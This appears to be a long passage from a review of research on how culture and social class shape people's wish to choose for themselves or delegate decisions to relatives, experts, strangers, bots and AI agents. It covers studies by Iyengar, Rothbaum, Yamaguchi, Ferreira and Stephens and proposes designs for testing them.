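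Iyengar and Lepper's Asian American children clearly preferred their own choice to a stranger's, while the Indian students were indifferent. The difference could come from age, from the particular cultures, or from the fact that the children had to work on what was chosen, while the students only had to own it. "Interdependent" samples don't all respond to strangers in the same way, and a finding about Asian American children may not hold for adults in India. Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to everyday purchases and to people in similar middle-class settings.

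A shopping assistant that learns a customer's taste from past purchases may also misjudge it. If a woman in Mumbai usually buys what suits her family, her purchases may be a good guide to what she will buy next but a poor guide to what she likes. An assistant that asked for her ratings and bought the highest-rated shirt might regularly choose one she would not have bought, though this method would serve many Americans well.

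### Whether an AI could be a trusted other

An AI system must do more than make good choices to become a trusted other. Miss Smith could presumably pick anagrams as well as the children's mothers could, and the children got the same ones either way, but they differed in who they believed had chosen the puzzles. According to Hernandez and Iyengar, what matters to Asian American children is whether the person who takes over a choice is a benevolent agent or an outsider. An AI agent would have to seem loyal to the user, which is hard if the user suspects that it favours hotels that pay its maker a commission. If Bao's results carry over to AI, the user would also have to feel close to it.

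Some people may feel that way about software they have used for years, and Ge and colleagues found that Chinese participants cared more than European Americans about connecting with AI. But feeling close to an AI may not be enough. If the girl with the anagrams worked hard because her mother would be proud of her, an AI could take the mother's place only if the girl thought it could be proud or disappointed. People might also accept an AI's choice because they trust the person it acts for. A daughter might welcome a hotel that the family's shared assistant chose on her mother's instructions, because she sees the choice as her mother's.

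Researchers could test these possibilities by adapting the maths game. Children or adults would all get the same icons, but some would choose them and others would be told that a close relative, a stranger or an AI had chosen. The AI could be one the participant has long used, one the family shares or one that belongs to an unknown company. If an AI's choices motivated interdependent people as much as a relative's did, they would be treating it as a trusted other, and if its choices motivated them no more than a stranger's, they would be treating it as an outsider. If people responded as though they had made the choice themselves, that would suggest they regard the AI as a tool. To address self-determination theory, the researchers would also have to ask people before the game whether they endorsed the choice.

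Even a clear result would apply to only some of what AI agents do. Iyengar and Lepper measured how keenly children worked on a task after someone had picked it. Such motivation matters if an AI chooses a person's language course or exercise plan, because the person still has to do the work. When an agent books a flight, it completes the whole job, so the traveller doesn't need to stay motivated. Someone who would have abandoned a course that an AI chose might be content with the seat it booked.

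## Changing circumstances or adjusting to them

Rothbaum, Weisz and Snyder (1982) argued in *Changing the World and Changing the Self* that people who leave a decision to someone else are often still trying to feel in control, but in a different way. Psychologists who studied helplessness in the 1970s had tended to see such people as having given up, and treated passivity, withdrawal and submissiveness as signs that someone no longer expected to influence anything.

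People use primary control when they change their circumstances to fit themselves, and secondary control when they change themselves to fit their circumstances. A man whose neighbour practises the piano every evening can ask her to stop or learn to enjoy it. Rothbaum and colleagues think that most people do some of both and adapt best when they combine the two. They expect people to turn to secondary control mostly after primary control has failed, though they admit that the evidence on the order is far from clear.

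### Four forms of control

Rothbaum and colleagues describe four forms of control, each with a primary and a secondary version. Predictive control comes from knowing what will happen, illusory control from having luck on one's side, vicarious control from a connection with someone powerful, and interpretive control from understanding events. An employee who hopes for a promotion could use all of them:

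| Form | Primary version | Secondary version |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | She finds out what the panel will ask, so that she can prepare | She expects to be turned down, so that a refusal won't hurt |
| Illusory | She wears her lucky shoes to improve her chances | She tells herself that luck comes and goes, and accepts her turn of bad luck |
| Vicarious | She gets her influential boss to recommend her | She takes pride in her boss's success as if it were her own |
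| Interpretive | She works out why she failed, so that she can do better next time | She decides that the refusal was a blessing, because she will see more of her children |

Secondary control can lead people to undermine their own success. In a 1971 experiment by Mettee, described by Rothbaum and colleagues, people failed one test, did well on a second and then had a chance to change their answers to the second. Those who expected a later interview that would probably confirm their earlier failure were more inclined to spoil their correct answers than those who expected no further feedback. People who were certain that the later verdict would be bad left their answers alone, apparently because they had no hopes to protect. Most attempts to repeat a similar, earlier experiment failed. Rothbaum and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier experiment had less reason to fear disappointment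 because they were not told of any later feedback.

It can be hard for an observer to tell whether someone is trying to change their circumstances or adjust to them. *Attributions Beliefs About Control and Adjustment to Breast Cancer* (1984) cites research in which cancer patients formed theories about why they had become ill. A patient who blames her diet may want to stop the cancer coming back, which is primary control, or she may just need to make sense of the illness.

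### Vicarious control

Vicarious control matters most for delegation. In its secondary form, people side with a parent, an employer, a leader or a god to share in their power, and submit to them in return. Rothbaum and colleagues give the example of a child who feels stronger after boasting that his father is stronger than another child's, even though the boast gets him nothing else.

As evidence, they cite an experiment by Hetherington and Frankie in which children tended to copy the picture preferences of whichever parent observers had rated as dominant. The children did so even when it was clear that their parents would never know, so they weren't trying to please anyone. But they may have thought that the dominant parent had better taste. To show vicarious control, researchers would also have to find that the children felt more powerful after copying.

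In the primary version, people use someone else's power to get a result. Someone who lets an experienced lawyer decide whether to settle a claim may be doing this. People can therefore give up the right to decide without giving up control. The two versions should also lead to different behaviour. A client who wants the best settlement should be willing to switch to a lawyer who gets slightly better results, while a client who enjoys being on a famous lawyer's side should be more reluctant. In all of this research, the powerful others were human or divine, not AI systems.

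### Japan and the United States

Two of the theory's three creators soon applied it to whole cultures. In *Standing Out and Standing In*, Weisz, Rothbaum and Blackburn (1984) argued that Americans lean toward primary control and Japanese people toward secondary control.

Weisz and colleagues cite a 1964 comparison of Japanese and American workers. In it, 54% of the Japanese workers said they would normally offer their immediate supervisor their seat on a crowded bus, compared with 4% of the Americans. The company was at least as important as their personal life to 66% of the Japanese workers and 24% of the Americans. Weisz and colleagues also retell a story about a company official in Japan who, after an interview in his own small office, took the visitor to see his section chief's office, which was three times the size, and proudly pointed out the chief's large desk.

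Japanese firms made group decisions through a procedure called *ringi*. Middle managers wrote a proposal, which was considered by colleagues at their own level and then by people above and below them, and the participants put their seals on the document. The procedure was designed to leave it unclear who was responsible. Weisz and colleagues argue that each manager gave up a personal say but gained certainty about how the decision would be made and that everyone would accept it. They see this certainty as predictive control, and the managers' identification with the group as vicarious control.

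Apart from the story of the desk, little of this evidence shows people's motives. A worker may give up his seat because he identifies with his supervisor, wants to be polite or fears for his job. Weisz and colleagues also found five studies comparing locus of control in the two countries, and the Japanese participants were more external in all five. But people who think luck matters a great deal don't necessarily seek control by adjusting to it.

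Weisz and colleagues call their article "frankly exploratory and speculative", and they acknowledge that Japanese students compete hard for places at the best schools. They suggest that the students do this partly to spare their families the shame of failure and to gain a prestigious school to identify with, which would make their ambition partly secondary control. That may be true of some students, but a theory that can count both giving way and competing as secondary control is difficult to test.

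### The Japanese replies

The psychologists Hiroshi Azuma and Hideo Kojima replied in the same issue of *American Psychologist*. Azuma objected that the term "secondary control" covers unlike things, and the Japanese review *二次的コントロールと調和を重視する文化* ("Secondary control and cultures that value harmony") takes up this criticism again. For example, a child who yields in a quarrel may be showing self-control, resigning himself, acting out of love, or earning goodwill so that others will support him when something more important is at stake.

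Kojima pointed out that people can change their circumstances without seeming to. In his example, a master of *rakugo*, a form of comic storytelling, is annoyed by a disciple who is singing too loudly and tells him, "How well you sing a song!" The disciple is proud for a moment, then realizes that the master is complaining. An observer who took the compliment literally would think the master had adjusted to the noise.

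Weisz, Rothbaum and Blackburn, in *Swapping Recipes for Control* (1984), largely agreed with both replies. They called the child's long-term strategy "backdoor" primary control. They also conceded that primary and secondary control differ partly in what a person intends, which observers can't see and people may not report accurately. This problem affects all research on the subject.

### Who acts, and what changes

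The social psychologist Susumu Yamaguchi developed Kojima's point in a chapter of Matsumoto's *The Handbook of Culture and Psychology* (2001). He distinguishes what people try to change from who does the changing. People can act openly themselves, hide that they are acting, get someone else to act for them, or act as part of a group. Yamaguchi argues that people who value harmony have good reason to prefer the last three, because acting openly can cause confrontations.

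Proxy control means getting someone else to act for you. An employee who asks her boss to argue for her promotion is using it, and so is a child who asks his parents for an expensive toy. Yamaguchi argues that this isn't giving up control, since people who use a proxy know what they want and need social skill to find a powerful helper and win them over. But the psychologist Albert Bandura warned that people who rely on others lose opportunities to develop their own skills.

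*Amae* is the expectation that someone close will indulge a request that would normally be inappropriate. Yamaguchi treats it as a kind of proxy control. He and Kim asked more than 1,000 Japanese people about *amae* and found that they associated it with love and trust, but also with selfishness and childishness.

Yamaguchi and others also tested whether people trust a group more than themselves. Participants drew lottery tickets that would decide whether they had to take a bitter drink. Some drew all four tickets themselves, while others drew one and believed that three other people in their group would draw the rest. The chances were the same either way. Japanese participants and American women thought they were less likely to get the drink when the group drew the tickets, while American men thought they were less likely to get it when they drew all the tickets themselves. *The Cultural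 Psychology of Control* (Yamaguchi, Gelfand and colleagues, 2005) likewise reports that Japanese participants were more optimistic in a group.

This result shows that people in both countries can have illusions about control, but they differ in whose control they overestimate. It doesn't show that Japanese people would rather let someone else decide, because participants had no choice about who drew the tickets. The American women's answers also make it hard to explain the difference by country alone.

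Sawaumi and Yamaguchi (2019), in *Control Orientations in the East and West*, deny that the difference between East and West lies in whether people change themselves or their surroundings. Sawaumi, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) argue that looking at how people's strategies vary with the situation can reconcile conflicting views about Japan. For example, the same woman might complain to a hotel about a cold room but say nothing to a colleague who keeps the office cold.

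### Regaining control or fitting in

By the 2000s, researchers were using "secondary control" to mean such different things that it was hard to draw conclusions from their work. Morling and Evered (2006), in *Secondary Control Reviewed and Defined*, argued that the term mixed two ideas. One is that people adjust to regain a sense of control. The other is that they fit in with their circumstances by accepting them. A man who loses his job and tells himself that he saw it coming may feel more in control. A woman who moves to a village for her husband's work and comes to like its slow pace may never think about control.

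Morling and Evered based their definition of secondary control on fitting in. *Simultaneous Development of a Multidimensional Fatalism Measure in English and Spanish* quotes them as saying that people adjust "some aspect of the self" and accept their circumstances as they are. Both parts are necessary. If the woman accepts that she has to live in the village but stays as impatient as before, she hasn't adjusted herself. Learning to drive so that she can get to the city every day would be an adjustment, but her real aim would be primary control because she still wouldn't have accepted her circumstances.

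Acceptance without adjustment is close to what people usually mean by giving up. Parker uses that combination in *Perceived control and treatment interventions in competitive achievement settings* to identify students who have relinquished control over their academic work. A questionnaire that measured only acceptance would group these students with others who had adapted well.

Under this definition, if Japanese workers care more about fitting in than American workers do, researchers don't have to assume that the Japanese workers secretly want control and are getting it indirectly. But six years after the definition was published, Takemura and Naka (2012), in *The Diversity of the Concept of Secondary Control*, still found it difficult to combine results because researchers had each used their own definition.

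### Whether primary control comes first everywhere

According to Jutta Heckhausen and Richard Schulz's lifespan theory, people of every age and culture strive for primary control, and secondary control exists to support it. They therefore disagree that fitting in can be an end in itself. In *A Motivational Theory of Life-Span Development*, Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2010) argue that this striving evolved because our ancestors had to act on their surroundings to find food, shelter and mates and to look after their children. Heckhausen, Wrosch and Schulz (2019) repeat the argument.

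The theory explains how people pursue a goal and how they let go of it. Someone who wants a promotion puts in more hours, which is primary control. She also imagines how proud she will be, which is secondary control because it works on her motivation. When her efforts are not enough, she asks senior coworkers for advice. Heckhausen and colleagues call this compensatory primary control, which also includes the use of technical aids such as wheelchairs. If the promotion becomes impossible, she plays down its importance, avoids blaming herself and saves her energy for goals she can still reach.

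In this theory, delegation can be a way of changing circumstances or of adjusting to them. An 80-year-old who asks her son to choose her insurance may be using his help to get a good policy, or she may have stopped caring about insurance so that she can concentrate on her garden. Heckhausen and colleagues expect people's power over their surroundings to decline in old age while their wish to influence them remains. On this view, an older person who hands over some decisions may be trying to keep control of other decisions.

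Critics object that the theory builds in a Western assumption. Schulz and Heckhausen (1996), in *A Life Span Model of Successful Aging*, equate successful ageing with developing and maintaining primary control. By that definition, no study could find that someone had aged successfully by giving up influence and fitting in. Heckhausen and colleagues defend objective standards, arguing that people rationalize their own lives when asked how satisfied they are, and that cultures largely agree on what makes a life successful, including health, intellectual ability and good social relations. But good social relations often depend on giving way to others, so agreement about these goals doesn't establish that primary control is the best way to reach them.

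Yamaguchi proposes instead that primary control takes priority only when biological needs are urgent, or in cultures where well-being depends largely on a sense of autonomy. A starving person in any culture will look for food. But a man who has planned a holiday trip when his parents want him home may be happier if he cancels it, particularly if he grew up valuing harmony.

Heckhausen and Schulz did not accept such limits. They titled their 1999 reply to a critic, Gould, *The primacy of primary control is a human universal*. In *Aging, culture and control*, they allow that culture partly shapes how people express their striving for control. That is reasonable, but it makes the disagreement harder to settle. If the man cancels his trip so that his parents will listen to him next time, Heckhausen and Schulz can count this as primary control too.

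A better test would look for people who permanently give up influence and are still better off by a measure both sides accept, such as physical health. *The control processes and subjective well-being of Chinese teachers* reports results that only partly agree with the lifespan theory, but it measured subjective well-being, which Heckhausen and colleagues consider a poor criterion of success.

### "You decide, doctor"

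Suppose a man of 68 has a small, slow-growing cancer. He can have surgery now, or have regular scans and wait. He tells his physician to decide. On the Control Preferences Scale, the set of cards that researchers use to ask patients about their role, he would pick the one on which the doctor decides alone. He might have any of four reasons:

- He has surrendered. He thinks that nothing will make much difference, so he accepts the illness, but he hasn't adjusted his hopes or plans to it.
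- He is using proxy control. He wants to live as long as possible and thinks the physician will choose better than he would.
- He is gaining vicarious control. He feels stronger because a distinguished physician has taken charge of his case.
- He is fitting in. He has accepted the cancer and changed his plans to suit it, and leaving the choice to the physician feels like the proper part for a patient to play.

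The same reasons could apply if he leaves the decision to his daughter. He may have stopped caring, think she is better at questioning doctors, be proud of how capable she is, or feel that a father in his family should now let his children look after him. As with the children whose mothers chose their puzzles, it may matter a great deal to him who decides.

To tell these reasons apart, a questionnaire would need questions about the result he expects, how he feels about the person deciding, whether he accepts the illness and whether he has adjusted to it. The table shows the answers that would point to each reason. A dash means the answer could go either way.

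| Statement | Surrender | Proxy control | Vicarious control | Fitting in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Whoever decides, it won't change much." | agree | disagree | – | – |
| "My physician will choose a better treatment than I would." | – | agree | – | – |
| "I feel stronger with this physician in charge." | disagree | – | agree | – |
| "I accept my illness as it is." | agree | – | – | agree |
| "I have changed my hopes and plans to suit it." | disagree | – | – | agree |

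The patient should rate every statement rather than pick the one that fits best, because he may have several reasons at once. He may also not know his reasons, or may not want to admit that he has given up, so researchers could also ask whether he would let another physician decide instead, one he has never met who gets slightly better results. If he wants the best treatment, he should switch. If he draws strength from his own physician, he should hesitate, and if he has surrendered, he shouldn't care.

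## Experiments on the value of choice in different countries

Three studies that covered several countries give reason to doubt that the wish to decide for oneself is a Western trait, although the research on Japanese workers and Asian American children can make it look like one. If it were a Western trait, Japanese people should give up little or nothing to keep a decision, and people in China or Turkey should see little value in having more options than they need. But the three studies measured different things, and only one measured what people would give up to keep a decision.

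### What French and Japanese students gave up

That study is by Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. They ran the delegation game, in which a principal names the lowest effort at which she would let an agent decide, with students in France and Japan. They also wanted to know why people value a decision right, and distinguished three possible motives:

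- Independence is a dislike of being affected by another person's decision.
- Power is a wish to affect another person's earnings or to decide on their behalf.
- Self-reliance is a wish to carry out one's own decision, whether or not anyone else is involved.

In the original game, any of these motives could lead a principal to keep the decision, because the agent is a person who would otherwise decide for her and whose earnings depend on what she does. Ferreira and colleagues therefore had some principals play with a bot, a simple computer program, with nobody else's money at stake. Delegating to the bot doesn't subject a principal to anyone's decision, and deciding herself gives her no power over anyone. If she still gives something up to keep the decision, self-reliance is the only one of the three motives that can explain it.

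Other principals played with a bot that made decisions for a human who only collected the earnings. A principal who kept the decision had power over that person's earnings, but if she delegated, a program still decided for her, not a person. Her motive for keeping the decision could therefore be power or self-reliance, but not independence.

The analysis covers 142 principals in France and 132 in Japan. The table shows the average number of points they gave up to keep a decision, adjusted for gender, field of study and several other characteristics. A hundred points were worth €2.50 in France and 300 yen in Japan.

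| Who would decide if the principal delegated | Motives that could apply | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | Independence, power, self-reliance | 41.3 (43 principals) | 19.3 (43) |
| A bot acting for another student | Power, self-reliance | 42.4 (41) | 31.4 (46) |
| A bot, with no other person involved | Self-reliance | 36.5 (58) | 40.9 (43) |

The size of the independence motive is the difference in value between playing with another student and playing with a bot that acts for a student, which is −1.1 points in France and −12.1 in Japan. Power is the difference between a bot that acts for a student and a bot on its own, which is 5.9 points in France and −9.5 in Japan. Self-reliance is the value with the bot on its own. It was the only motive with a reliably positive effect, and it was about as strong in Japan as in France.

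Ferreira and colleagues had expected French students to care more about all three motives. On self-reliance, the data are consistent with anything from an 8-point lead for the French students to a 17-point lead for the Japanese. The results for the other motives are also uncertain. The data could still fit a wish for power worth as much as 18 points among the French students.

When the delegate was another student, however, French principals gave up about twice as much as Japanese ones, and this difference was reliable. A researcher who had used only human delegates might well have concluded that Westerners care more about making their own decisions. The Swiss students in the original experiment would not have fit that conclusion well, because they gave up 27 points, between the French and Japanese figures and not reliably different from the Japanese one.

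The Japanese students gave up about twice as much to keep a decision from a bot as to keep it from a person. Consistent with this, they demanded an average effort of 61 from the bot in the game but only 52 from another student. The French students demanded 64 from the bot and 61 from another student. People still valued deciding when no other person was involved, so this value is not just a dislike of being subject to another person's decision. Ferreira and colleagues suggest that Japanese students may, on balance, have disliked independence from other people and power over them. For example, a student might feel uncomfortable about taking a decision away from a fellow student but not from a program.

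The bot chose its effort at random, so the students may have been avoiding randomness instead. Ferreira and colleagues tested this with another 172 principals in Rennes and Osaka, some of whom played with a bot that chose the same effort 95% of the time. Making the bot predictable did not reliably reduce what people gave up to keep the decision, and may have increased it in Rennes. But unlike an AI agent that books hotels, this bot had no skill, and it always picked the project that paid its own side more (where the two differed). People might give up less to keep a decision from software that is good at its job and works for them.

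"Self-reliance" is also a generous name for whatever remains when no one else is involved. A student who misunderstood the game and always set the minimum effort too high would look self-reliant in every version. The researchers tried to prevent this by giving students practice questions and correcting their answers, though they admit that the game is abstract and demanding. Self-reliance may not be the main motive elsewhere. In an experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, in which players said how much they would pay to have their own choice carried out, independence did matter, but power did not, which was also the case in France and Japan.

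All the participants were students, and Ferreira and colleagues point out that students may be among the most westernized people in a non-Western country. Differences between French and Japanese people in general could therefore be larger than those found among the students.

### Judging other people's options

The later paper *Freedom counts* (Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 4,902 adults of all ages in Brazil, China, Colombia, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Portugal, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants read about two men, Mr Green and Mr Yellow, who are identical except that their insurance plans let them choose from different sets of hospitals. Each man needs minor surgery and four days in hospital to recover. The hospitals are equally good at surgery and differ only in their comfort and the quality of their staff other than doctors.

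In one comparison, Mr Green can use only a hospital that scores 80% for staff and 75% for comfort. Mr Yellow can use the same hospital or one that scores 71% for staff and 89% for comfort. Participants said who had more freedom of choice, which hospital was best, and who had the better plan, all things considered. Suppose a participant thinks that Mr Yellow has more freedom and that the shared hospital is the best one. If freedom matters only because it leads to a better hospital, the two plans are equally good. A participant who still says that Mr Yellow's plan is better therefore seems to value freedom for itself.

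Of the participants, 85% made a judgement like this at least once in 15 comparisons. This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because each person had only about seven opportunities to do so. Someone who cared only about the best hospital, but answered wrongly one time in ten, would have about an even chance of making at least one such judgement in seven opportunities. Ferreira and colleagues argue that mistakes are more likely to hide a taste for freedom than to create the appearance of one. People made such a judgement in 48% of the comparisons where they had the opportunity, which is a better guide. They did so 27% of the time when they thought the plan with more freedom had a worse best hospital.

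Even the 48% may be too high as a measure of how much people value extra options. In one comparison, both plans included the same two good hospitals, but one also included a terrible hospital, rated 20% for staff and 30% for comfort. Only 25% of participants thought the plan with the terrible hospital was better, while 28% thought it was worse and the rest saw no difference. Yet by the researchers' measure, people valued freedom for itself in almost half of the relevant cases. This is partly because some participants said that the plan with fewer hospitals was better and offered more freedom. The published figures imply that these participants gave at least a quarter of the answers that counted as valuing freedom in this comparison. They may have said the plan offered more freedom just because they liked it.

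The countries were fairly similar. After adjustments for age, education and other characteristics, the average participant made such judgements between 2.9 times (in France) and 4.0 times (in Turkey). An earlier version of Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues' *Freedom counts* puts the Chinese participants about 0.4 above the Americans, the opposite of what one would expect if valuing choice were Western. It also shows that the measure is sensitive to the order of the questions. When the question about the best hospital came before the one about freedom, the overall rate was 52% instead of 44%.

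The samples matched each country's population only by age and gender. About 85% of the Chinese participants had a university degree, compared with 40% of the Americans. The survey therefore shows that many educated Chinese people value options for others, but it provides less evidence about people in China with little schooling. The Japanese participants found the survey much harder than the other participants did, rating its ease at 4.8 on a ten-point scale, compared with an overall average of 7.6.

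Judging for Mr Green and Mr Yellow also differs from keeping one's own decision. Participants gave up nothing for the extra hospitals and didn't have to live with a mistake. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Le Lec and Tarroux in which people choosing for themselves valued a menu less than their favourite item on it, perhaps because they feared choosing badly. A woman could believe that every patient deserves a choice of five hospitals and still dread picking one herself. Ferreira and colleagues therefore treat the answers mainly as views about policy.

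Neither man in the story delegates anything. The results show that many people in all ten countries think options are worth having. They do not show that these people would refuse to let a relative, a doctor or an AI system decide, because wanting options is different from wanting to decide.

### Too few options and too many

People were asked about their own lives in a 2022 study by Elena Reutskaja, of the business school IESE, with Cheek, Iyengar and Schwartz.

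Researchers surveyed 7,436 adults in Brazil, China, India, Japan, Russia and the United States about soft drinks, cars, homes, doctors, jobs and education. For each, people estimated how many options they had, said how many they would ideally like, and rated their satisfaction. The researchers counted anyone with fewer options than their ideal as deprived of choice, and anyone with more as overloaded.

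According to Behavioral Scientist's *Is Having Too Many Choices (Versus Too Few) Really the Greater Problem*, people had too few options 51% of the time, too many 14% of the time and the number they wanted 35% of the time. Having too many was common only in the United States, and even there mainly for homes and soft drinks. People reported it 6% of the time in Russia and 5% in India. IESE's *Rethinking choice overload* (2021) adds that having too few options was more common for jobs, schools and doctors than for consumer goods.

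Deprivation was also associated with dissatisfaction in all six countries, usually more strongly than overload was. In Japan and China, people with more options than they wanted were no less satisfied in some of the six areas. These results are good evidence that people outside the West want options, and that companies that cut their ranges to spare customers from overload may be addressing a largely American problem. They don't show that having too few options causes dissatisfaction, since people who dislike their jobs may be more likely to say they had too few to choose from.

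The figures also can't show which country wants the most choice, because they compare what people want with what they have. Suppose an American has 30 soft drinks to choose from and would like 20, while an Indian has 5 and would like 10. The American is overloaded and the Indian is deprived, but the American wants twice as many options. Deprivation could be more common in one country because people there want more choice, or because shops and employers there offer less.

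People may also want more options without valuing the act of deciding for its own sake. In *Choice freedom*, Botti, Iyengar and McGill describe choice as giving people both a sense of autonomy and a way to get the outcomes they want. Someone with one job offer may want three more only because one of them might pay better.

### A shared wish with different limits

These studies seem to conflict with the evidence that Asian American children worked hardest on puzzles they thought their mothers had chosen, and that Indian students' choices followed their own tastes less closely. But both sets of findings could be right if people everywhere want control over their lives but disagree about which decisions are personal and who may share in them. For example, a woman in Mumbai and a woman in Lyon might both refuse to let a stranger choose their apartments. The woman in Mumbai might see the choice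 as her whole family's and be glad if her mother made it, while the woman in Lyon might resent her mother's involvement.

Savani and colleagues describe Indian students as responding to what people important to them want and expect. Someone who does this is still acting on purpose, and may object strongly if an outsider takes over.

The evidence only partly fits this reading, which predicts that cultures should differ mainly in how willing people are to let family and friends decide for them. The Asian American children did better with their own choices than with a stranger's, and Japanese students gave up as much as French students to keep a decision from a bot, as the reading predicts. But the Japanese students gave up much less than the French to keep a decision from another student, even though that student was a stranger. The Indian students who liked a pen equally well whether they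 or an experimenter had picked it don't fit the reading either. One could reply that they didn't regard a pen as a personal matter, but if researchers can say this after every such result, no experiment could count against the reading.

To test this reading properly, researchers would first have to ask people which decisions they consider personal and whom they would let share them. They could then run the delegation game with a relative, a friend, a stranger and a bot as the delegate, preferably with ordinary adults and not just students. If the reading is right, people in different countries should give up similar amounts to keep a personal decision from a stranger or a bot, and differ mainly when the delegate is someone close.

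Several results would contradict it. If people in some country gave up nothing to keep a decision from a stranger or a bot, even a decision they had called personal, the wish for control would not be shared across countries. If French people gave up twice as much as Japanese people whatever the decision and whoever the delegate, the two countries would differ in how strongly people want to decide, not in which decisions they keep from whom. And if people in both countries were equally unwilling to let their own mothers make the same decisions, culture would not explain who may share a decision, and the anagram results would need another explanation.

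## Social class and the meaning of choice

People in the same country may also learn different things about choosing. Markus and Schwartz (2010), in *Does Choice Mean Freedom and Well-Being?*, argue that it is mainly college-educated Americans who express themselves by choosing, while working-class Americans learn to respond to other people and to circumstances they can't change. A simpler explanation is that people with less money have had worse options, and so have less reason to expect that choosing will benefit them. None of the main experiments on this question tested whether people would let a machine choose for them.

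### What children learn about choosing

Middle-class parents typically offer small children choices, according to Markus and Schwartz. A parent might ask a girl whether she would like to go to bed now or have a bath first. She goes to bed either way, but she learns that she has preferences and that adults take them seriously. Working-class parents, they argue, more often teach children to think of others first, follow rules and respect authority. This can be sensible preparation for jobs in which people get ahead by fitting in.

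On this account, middle-class settings encourage the independent model of the self and working-class settings the interdependent one. Markus and Schwartz say that schools, media and other institutions promote interdependence in East Asia, whereas in working-class America it comes mainly from having low status. Stephens, Townsend and Dittmann (2018) add that people of every class have both models and tend to act on the one they have used more. For example, a hospital cleaner who defers to supervisors all week may still be very particular about her own kitchen.

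### Pens, CDs and a friend's car

In 2005, Snibbe and Markus compared middle-class Americans, who had a college education, with working-class Americans, who had a high school education. In one experiment, participants chose between the CDs they had ranked fifth and sixth. Middle-class participants then liked the chosen CD more than before, but working-class participants did not. Psychologists usually interpret this increase in liking as a way of justifying a choice that reflects on oneself.

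That difference is hard to interpret. Someone who picks the sixth-ranked CD probably liked it more than her ranking suggested, so she may rate it higher the second time even if her taste hasn't changed. If working-class participants paid less attention to their own tastes when choosing, their ratings would rise less for that reason alone.

The researchers also tested how people react when someone takes away their choice. According to the Association for Psychological Science, participants chose a pen, and the experimenter then told them they couldn't have it and gave them another. Middle-class Americans reacted badly and rated the substitute lower than a pen they had chosen freely. Working-class Americans did neither, like the Indian students in the same kind of experiment.

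Stephens, Markus and Townsend (2007) let participants take one of five pens, most of them in one colour and one or two in another. Working-class Americans were much less likely than middle-class Americans to take a pen in the rarer colour. They may have wanted to be like other people, but they may also have cared little about the colour. If four of the five pens are the same colour, someone who grabs one without looking will get that colour 80% of the time. The preference for the rarer colour is therefore what needs explaining. In an earlier version of the experiment at an airport, 78% of European Americans took the single odd pen, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

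A question about cars gave clearer evidence that some people enjoy having what others have. The researchers asked participants how they would feel if a friend bought the same car as theirs. One middle-class participant answered, "I'd be disappointed because my car is no longer unique." A working-class participant answered, "Cool. Let's start a car club!"

### Taking what someone offers

Everyone in the 2007 experiments had to choose something. Stephens, Fryberg and Markus (2010), in *When Choice Does Not Equal Freedom*, let people accept a gift instead. They recruited 89 White adults and classified the 47 without a four-year college degree as working class and the other 42 as middle class. After a short survey, a student experimenter offered each participant a decorative pen as a thank-you gift and said they could take it or see the other options in the drawer. 75% of the working-class participants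 accepted the pen, compared with 52% of the middle-class participants.

The sample was so small that the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 42 percentage points. Participants also saw the pen before taking it, so they were approving the experimenter's choice rather than fully delegating the decision. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that working-class participants may have wanted to show respect to the experimenter or avoid being a burden.

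To check whether working-class people dislike choice, the researchers then asked 787 White undergraduates for up to three words they associated with it. This time they counted students as working class if neither parent had a four-year degree. On average, 56% of the working-class students' words were positive and 19% negative, compared with 61% and 14% for the middle-class students. Words about freedom made up 13% of the working-class answers and 18% of the middle-class ones. Both groups thought well of choice, and the gaps between them were all less than a fifth of a standard deviation.

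In a third study, 65 White women at a state university watched another woman, who was working for the researchers, try on a shirt. She either chose the shirt herself or was handed it by the experimenter. The 28 working-class participants, again classified by their parents' education, liked the shirt about one standard deviation more when the experimenter had picked it. Middle-class participants liked it more when the woman had chosen it herself, though that difference could be due to chance.

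The women who watched had no options to worry about and no gift to refuse politely, so the third study is better evidence than the gift experiment that working-class Americans have learned a different idea of how people should behave. But that evidence comes from comparing two groups of perhaps 14 working-class women each. Stephens and colleagues also argue that watching someone choose made these women irritable and upset, although their ratings of those feelings averaged only 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

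### Following the crowd

Na and colleagues (2016), in *Social-Class Differences in Consumer Choices*, tested whether other people's preferences could change a person's choices. They showed 43 students at the University of Texas at Dallas 60 pairs of products that differed only in style, such as two pens. After each choice, the students learned what most earlier participants had supposedly picked. The majority agreed with the student on half the pairs and disagreed on the other half. The students later chose again from all 60 pairs.

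Working-class students, whose mothers had no bachelor's degree, changed their minds 4.4 times on average when the majority had disagreed with them and 1.9 times when it had agreed. Middle-class students, whose mothers had a degree, changed theirs 2.5 and 2.3 times, respectively. Even the working-class students kept about 85% of the choices that the majority had rejected. The middle-class students dealt with disagreement differently, in that they were more likely to misremember what other people had picked in a way that made their own choices seem popular.

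A second experiment repeated the result with 61 American students and added 46 students of East Asian or Indian descent at the same university, most of them from abroad. Both middle-class and working-class Asian students followed the majority. The middle-class students among them changed an average of 4.9 times after disagreement and 2.5 times after agreement, much like working-class Americans.

Na and colleagues also cite workplace research in which people in higher positions conformed more in Japan but not in the United States. If people conformed only because they lacked power and money, those higher up would conform less in both countries. A senior manager in Japan may have more options than a clerk and also more reason to care how others see her choices.

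### Worse options or different values

Both the cultural theory and its main rival involve constraint. Stephens and Townsend (2013) argue that people with little money and little control often have to rely on others and adjust to situations, and that over time this makes them see themselves as more interdependent. The disagreement is over whether this attitude would last once the constraint was gone. A cleaner who moves to a well-paid job with real options might start asking what else is available, or she might go on accepting what she is offered.

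Bad options could produce the same behaviour as a learned value. Imagine that two women are each offered a pen worth 50 points to them, and that the awkwardness of asking to see another would take away 2 points. The first woman thinks the other pen is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 100 points. It has a one-in-two chance of being better, by an average of 25 points, so the expected gain from seeing it is 12.5 points. The second has found that alternatives are usually poor, and thinks the other pen is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 60 points. It has a one-in-six chance of being better, by an average of 5 points, so the expected gain is only 0.8 points. The first woman should ask and the second shouldn't, although neither places any intrinsic value on deciding.

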